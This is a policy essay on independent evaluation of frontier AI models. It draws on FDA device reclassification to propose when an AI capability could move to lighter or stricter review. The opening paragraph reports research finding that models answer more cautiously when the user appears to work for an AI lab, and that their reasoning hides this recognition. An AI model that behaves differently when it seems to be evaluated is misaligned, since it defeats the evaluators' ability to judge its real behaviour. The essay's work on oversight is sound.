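A model's behaviour can also depend on who is evaluating it. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but evaluators can't easily correct for them because newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't seem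 to expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both tests and samples of ordinary use, but before release they can sample only the developer's own use.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their firms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised evaluators a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments begin now and run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned with human intentions. They would therefore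 address internal use, which reviews at release miss.

The closeness that gives evaluators this access also threatens their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators who go to the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who are becoming their friends. Rotating the evaluators might help, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports while factories still chose and paid their auditors. It would be safer to have one team collect evidence inside the company and another team, which has no contact with the company's staff, judge that evidence. Stein and colleagues separate these two steps, which makes this easy to arrange.

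Developers also want to control what evaluators publish. Amodei reserved the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but said Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Redactions can remove much of a report even when they leave the evaluator's conclusion in place, as in METR's assessment. A regulator could require the full report so that its own staff can judge whether each redaction is justified.

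In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish independence from mere participation. They ask who has power over the evaluation, on what terms evaluators get access, whether the resources are adequate, and whether evaluators could choose their targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval. They divide power into authority over test design and authority over the computing, data, money and model access that the tests need.

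They applied these questions to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent.

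That result is partly built into the definition of independence, which Adan and colleagues say includes secure resources. The distinction is still useful for frontier models. Adan and colleagues treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own money for as long as it lasts, but they treat free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. On that view, an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic but uses its models for free, is independent in its judgement but depends on Anthropic for resources. Guaranteed access for a fixed period would help it more than a larger allowance that the developer could cancel.

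Independence and access are also of little use if the review's question is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An evaluator should therefore be free to follow up unexpected results, and should report those findings separately from the results of planned tests.

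### Why developers limit access

Developers cite trade secrets, security and the immaturity of the field as their main reasons for limiting access. All three appear in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The paper opposed a draft rule that would have given evaluators enough time, computing and engineering support, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that these terms went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of showing models to selected assessors under strict conditions. It preferred approaches such as outside research and rewards for people who report faults after release.

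Those alternatives are valuable, but they can't inform the decision whether to release a model. They also leave out models the developer uses only internally.

Companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets, since a description of how they train their models could be worth a great deal to a competitor, but this is mainly a reason to control where the information goes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, secure rooms or systems from which evaluators can't copy data, and loss of accreditation for anyone who leaks. The company under review and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. If a developer objected to a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide.

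Security is a better reason for caution. Each person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack, and the results of a weapons test could themselves be dangerous. Stein and colleagues would require security clearances for the most sensitive tests. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, which GovAI argues allows deeper access under stronger controls. Many tests don't require a copy of the weights, because the developer can run an evaluator's code on its own machines. The evaluator then has to trust the developer to run the code honestly, so someone should occasionally check that it does.

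The field's immaturity is a good reason not to let one evaluator's uncertain result decide a release by itself. It doesn't justify restricting access, because evaluators can't develop reliable methods for models they aren't allowed to examine. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation and several other industries, public bodies wrote better standards after years of access to companies' information. The same caution applies to developers' own tests, which rely on the same immature methods.

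### Too few evaluators

Even with money and access, a regulator might not find enough qualified people. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), cited by Kalkar and colleagues, reports that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology found that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people they evaluate. Even if they are honest, such evaluators could overlook the same dangers as the developer.

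Strict rules against conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse, because excluding everyone who had recently worked for a frontier company would rule out many of the people who know how these models are built. Without any exclusions, though, reviewers would often be judging their former colleagues. A reasonable compromise is a mixed team in which former employees could help collect evidence, but people without recent ties to the developer would judge it. Anyone who owns shares in the developer, or whose close family does, should have no part in the review.

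Nobody knows how many people a public institute would need. Stein and colleagues took the audit staff of other American regulators and scaled them to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. Scaling from the FDA's device reviewers gives 100 to 200 people, from aviation inspectors 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity staff 1,250 to 2,000. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of reviews, because a few large companies may release only a few models. They also estimate that some tests need up to a dozen people for a single threat. At that rate, a full review of four threats at once could occupy nearly 50 people.

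Training programmes and grants for new evaluation groups would increase the supply of evaluators, and regulators could test evaluators' skills before approving them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which sometimes mix test samples with known answers into ordinary casework. An AI regulator could plant a fault in a model and see which evaluators find it. This would directly measure whether reviewers can do the job, which the comparison of nine industries does not.

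Until there are more good evaluators, a regulator should assign the best ones to full reviews and leave routine compliance audits to ordinary audit firms. It should also avoid approving weak evaluators to shorten the queue, because a delay is visible, while a review by someone who could not have found the fault looks the same as a good one. The backlog at Europe's notified bodies shows how strong the pressure to approve them can become.

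## Moving a capability to lighter or stricter review

A regulator short of good reviewers can free some of them by moving well-understood capabilities to lighter review. It also needs a way to move a capability to stricter review when the capability proves more dangerous than expected. The FDA has reclassified devices in both directions, but slowly.

### How a device type changes class

The FDA can reclassify a type of device on its own initiative or after a manufacturer petitions. Before moving a device type to a lower class, the agency should know from experience how the device fails and which rules would prevent those failures.

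The evidence for moving a device to lighter review can exist for years before the regulator is able to use it. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives the example of soft contact lenses. The main evidence for moving daily-wear lenses from class III to class II was in manufacturers' PMA applications, and the FDA could not use much of it because it was not public. The agency took ten years to announce the change, in 1994, and extended-wear lenses stayed in class III.

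Class II types have mostly lost their 510(k) requirement in batches, often because Congress pressed for it. For a batch in 1998, the FDA used four criteria:

- Nobody had reported a death involving the device in previous years.
- The agency understood which characteristics make the device safe and effective.
- Users could easily detect a change to the device, or changes were unlikely to raise the risk.
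- Changes were unlikely to produce a new type of device.

The FDA has since proposed another list of exemptions, and AdvaMed's *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (2026) is the device industry's response.

Moves to stricter review are slow mainly because they create more work for the regulator. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) cites averages of 1,200 hours for a PMA review and 20 hours for a 510(k), so a device moved from 510(k) to PMA takes about 60 times as much staff time. The court concluded that the FDA "simply could not keep up". By 1983, about 1,000 of the 1,100 class III devices introduced since 1976 had reached the market without PMA. The FDA did not require PMA for metal-on-metal hips and prolapse mesh until 2016.

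An AI regulator could avoid the contact-lens problem by reserving the right, in every review, to use the results for later classification decisions. To move a capability to stricter review quickly, it would also need reviewers with free time.

### What happened after the FDA relaxed review

Rogers studied what happened to device types after the FDA moved them to a lower class, with lighter review. Patents and injury reports were rising for most devices anyway. To separate the effect of reclassification from that trend, Rogers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in similar types that did not move from the change in those that did. The design is "stacked", meaning that each reclassified type has its own comparison group and the analysis pools the comparisons. This keeps types that have already moved from serving as a baseline for later ones.

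Rogers compared the reclassified device types with three groups. The preferred group matched each reclassified type with the two most similar types that the FDA never reclassified. The second used devices for similar conditions, comparing daily-wear lenses with extended-wear lenses, for example. The third used types that the FDA reclassified later. The reclassified types and their comparison groups followed similar trends before the change.

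The table shows the results with the preferred comparison group. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Yearly average per device type | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62* | 16.46 | +10.35 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00* | – | – |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36* | 7.45 | +5.38* |
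| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

After a move from class III to class II, patents rose by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. The least experienced firms increased their submissions by roughly 850% and the most experienced by about 50%, which suggests that the cost and complexity of premarket approval had been keeping newcomers out.

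After a move from class II to class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Rogers's estimate implies that prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers gives the fall as 32%, but the estimate is a drop of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price. It covers only 15 device types, several of them routine laboratory tests, and the drop in the logarithm shrinks to 0.14 when human coders instead of a language model match devices to procedures.

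Rogers reports that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after devices moved from class III to class II, and that they fell after devices moved from class II to class I.

### How far to trust the safety results

The first of those safety findings is less reassuring than it sounds. Reported hospitalisations rose by a statistically significant amount relative to the preferred comparison group, and by about as much relative to the other two, though not significantly. An earlier slide presentation by Rogers, also called *Regulating the Innovators*, had the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety". Part of the rise in hospitalisations may reflect more patients using the devices, since many more products came onto the market. Rogers could not check this because only three of the 12 types that moved had usable data on procedures. With so few types, the study can't rule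 out a substantial increase in harm.

The fall in hospitalisations after moves from class II to class I has a different problem. Hospitalisations cannot drop by 1.77 a year from a starting level of 0.14, so most of the difference must come from a rise in the comparison group. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler suggests a change in reporting as a possible cause. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, the same year that many of these device types moved. If this affected the two groups differently, it could look like a change in safety.

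Rogers has answered part of this objection. People other than manufacturers also reported fewer serious events, and the 1996 change did not affect their reports. Recalls fell too, by about half, though the drop began only about seven years after the moves. The direction of the result is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Neither result is strong evidence about other devices. All the types were established products, and none kept patients alive. The FDA chose them because they seemed safe for their class. Fiedler doubts that the class III findings would apply to the rest of that class, and asks why the FDA had treated the class II types differently from their supposed matches. Fiedler still accepts the study's best-supported finding, that classification can have a large effect on patents and new firms.

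### Whether lawsuits can replace review

Rogers's main explanation for the safety gains is liability. In the early 1990s, courts often dismissed injury claims against makers of class II devices because the FDA had cleared the product. When a device type moved to class I, its makers lost that defence and so had a reason to spend more on safety, until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected damages.

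The Supreme Court has since made a patient's right to sue depend heavily on how the device reached the market. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defective Medtronic lead that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). Medtronic argued that federal law barred her suit. The court disagreed because clearance meant only that the lead was equivalent to an older one, and clearance did not require any particular design. The FDA had warned Medtronic in a letter not to present the clearance as official approval.

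Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when his doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure and it burst in his artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval (PMA), and in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this approval barred the family's claims. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect add a state requirement to the federal ones. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. Justice Ginsburg dissented, quoting a former FDA chief counsel who wrote that even thorough regulation of a critical device "may fail to identify potential problems".

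Patients therefore have the weakest right to sue over the devices that receive the strictest review. Moving a device type to class II can restore some of that right, but courts may still bar claims where the FDA has written special controls for that type.

Two of Rogers's tests support the liability explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which have more to lose in court. The second test looked at 2015, when the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 device types. Patients could mostly sue the makers of these devices already, and neither serious events nor recalls changed noticeably.

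The 2015 result also fits Fiedler's explanation, since no change in reporting coincided with it. The timing of the earlier moves is also a problem for the liability theory, because the Lohr decision came in June 1996, so types that stayed in class II lost much of their legal protection in the same year as many of those that moved. Whichever explanation is right, the 2015 result may be the study's most useful finding for a regulator, because it suggests that ending light review of familiar, low-risk products need not increase harm.

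Liability alone has also failed. Before 1976, makers of medical devices already faced lawsuits, but most devices needed no federal review. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, between 1970 and 1974. By mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths, and by early 1976 more than 500 lawsuits had been filed. The lawsuits could compensate some victims, but they came too late to prevent the injuries.

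### Why older device types did better

Rogers's other explanation is product maturity. While people are still discovering how a product fails, a company doesn't know where to direct its safety spending, and tests before sale reveal a lot. Once the failures are familiar, engineers can write standards that address them, and review adds less.

To test this, Rogers compared the effect of each move with the age of the device type, counted from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. Rogers measured safety by the share of reported events that were serious. On the fitted line, moving a device type from class III to II raised this share only if the type was less than about 30 years old. For moves from class II to I, the threshold was about 63 years.

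These ages are rough. The first comes from 25 device types, and the second from a trend that was not significant at the 5% level. Age is also only a proxy for knowledge. Metal-on-metal hip implants, for example, were decades old and still poorly understood. Instead of waiting 30 years, an AI regulator should measure knowledge directly by checking how well test results have predicted what happened in use.

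### What would have to be true for AI

Rogers's results would be a good guide to an AI capability only if the capability resembled the reclassified devices. People would need to know the main ways it fails and have standards that address them. The regulator would need incident reports and a measure of how much people use the capability. An injured person would need to be able to trace the harm to a company that could pay.

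A tool that transcribes meetings might meet all these conditions. An agent that acts on computer networks meets few of them. It would also fail the FDA's 1998 criteria, because users can't easily detect a change in the underlying model and an update may give the agent abilities that amount to a new type of product.

A company's ability to pay matters because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Suppose a defect has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A firm with $5 billion in assets expects to lose $10 million, but a firm with $50 million expects to lose only $500,000. This is a particular problem for deregulation because small firms respond most to lighter rules and have the least to lose in court. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand safety measures.

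If the harm is catastrophic, even the largest developer, like the small firm, could not pay for it. Suppose a developer has assets of $500 billion and a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, or 5% of that. Insurance would help little, because insurers also have limited funds and have no record of such losses to base prices on. Victims of an engineered disease might never learn which model had helped the attacker, and no court could compensate the dead. Liability is therefore a reasonable partial substitute for review only where a company could pay for the worst plausible harm.

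Lawmakers also have to decide whether developers should be immune from lawsuits over a model that passes outside review. Immunity would encourage developers to accept review, but it would leave people unprotected if the reviewer missed something. Since AI reviewers' methods are still weak, it would be safer to let courts treat a passed review as evidence that the developer took care, rather than as a reason to dismiss the lawsuit.

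### Conditions for moving a capability down

A capability could move down one step, from full to light outside review or from light review to the developer's own testing, if it met four conditions:

1. A long run of outside reviews, by teams that the regulator chose and paid, found no serious fault that the developers' own tests had missed.
2. Those teams had found most of the faults that the regulator planted to test them.
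3. Results in use had stayed within the range that the tests predicted.
4. A published standard covered the known ways of failing, and developers could pay for the worst plausible harm.

Showing that the first condition is met takes many reviews. After ten clean reviews in a row, the true rate at which reviews find a missed fault could still be as high as 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and after 29 it could still be as high as about 10%. Reviews of ten versions of the same model also provide less evidence than reviews of ten different models.

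The more damage a missed fault would do, the longer the run of clean reviews should be. Suppose a light review costs $1 million and a missed fault would do $20 million of damage. The review is worth its cost if it finds such a fault more than once in 20 reviews. After 59 clean reviews, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. If a missed fault would do $10 billion of damage, the regulator would need about 30,000 clean reviews. A clean record can therefore justify ending outside review of a modest danger, but not of a severe one. Capabilities with the highest severity score should never move below light outside review.

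The second condition keeps a regulator from concluding that models are safe when reviewers are missing their faults. If a team finds only half of the planted faults, ten clean reviews in a row are compatible with serious faults in 52% of the models. The regulator should then replace the reviewers and leave the capability's review route unchanged.

The conditions would have at least roughly separated the contact lenses from the metal-on-metal hips. The FDA had a decade of clinical evidence on daily-wear lenses, but the hips would have failed the third condition because nobody had validated their wear tests.

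After moving a capability to lighter review, the regulator should still send about a tenth of the models with that capability, chosen at random, through the stricter review. Without that sample, it would have no new evidence on whether the move was a mistake. Utah's acne pilot loosens supervision after set numbers of patients, but a similar count of trouble-free cases would not reveal faults that nobody had looked for.

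### Conditions for moving a capability up

Moves to stricter review should need less evidence, because a delay can cost lives while an unnecessary review mostly costs money. Any one of three events could be enough:

- **An incident.** The capability causes serious harm, or comes close to it, in a way the last review did not predict.
- **A new ability.** A model succeeds for the first time at a dangerous task on a list that the regulator keeps.
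- **A failed prediction.** Results in use fall clearly outside the range that the tests predicted.

The last of these can work before anyone is hurt. Suppose tests predict that a safety filter will let through one dangerous request in 1,000. In a sample of 10,000 dangerous requests, about ten should get through. If the trigger is set at 20 or more getting through, chance alone would set it off about once in 300 samples. The same kind of trigger might have flagged the ASR hip when the Australian registry first reported the hip's high revision rate.

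If an incident can move a capability to stricter review, developers have a reason to hide incidents, so hiding an incident or reporting it late should also move the developer's models to stricter review. Moving the whole capability after one incident could also punish every developer for one company's carelessness. To limit this, only the model involved would move at first, while outsiders tried to reproduce the failure in similar models. If they succeeded, the whole capability would move.

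Moves in either direction should have an expiry date. An emergency move to stricter review could lapse after six months unless the regulator published evidence for keeping it, which would protect developers from a hasty decision that nobody revisits. A move to lighter review could lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it using new reviews and incident data. If the regulator delayed, the capability would return to stricter review, whereas the FDA's delays kept metal-on-metal hips on the lighter route for longer.

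The regulator might still renew every decision automatically to avoid the work, so it should have to publish the number of reviews behind each renewal and their findings. It should also spread out the expiry dates to avoid a backlog like Europe's for device certificates.
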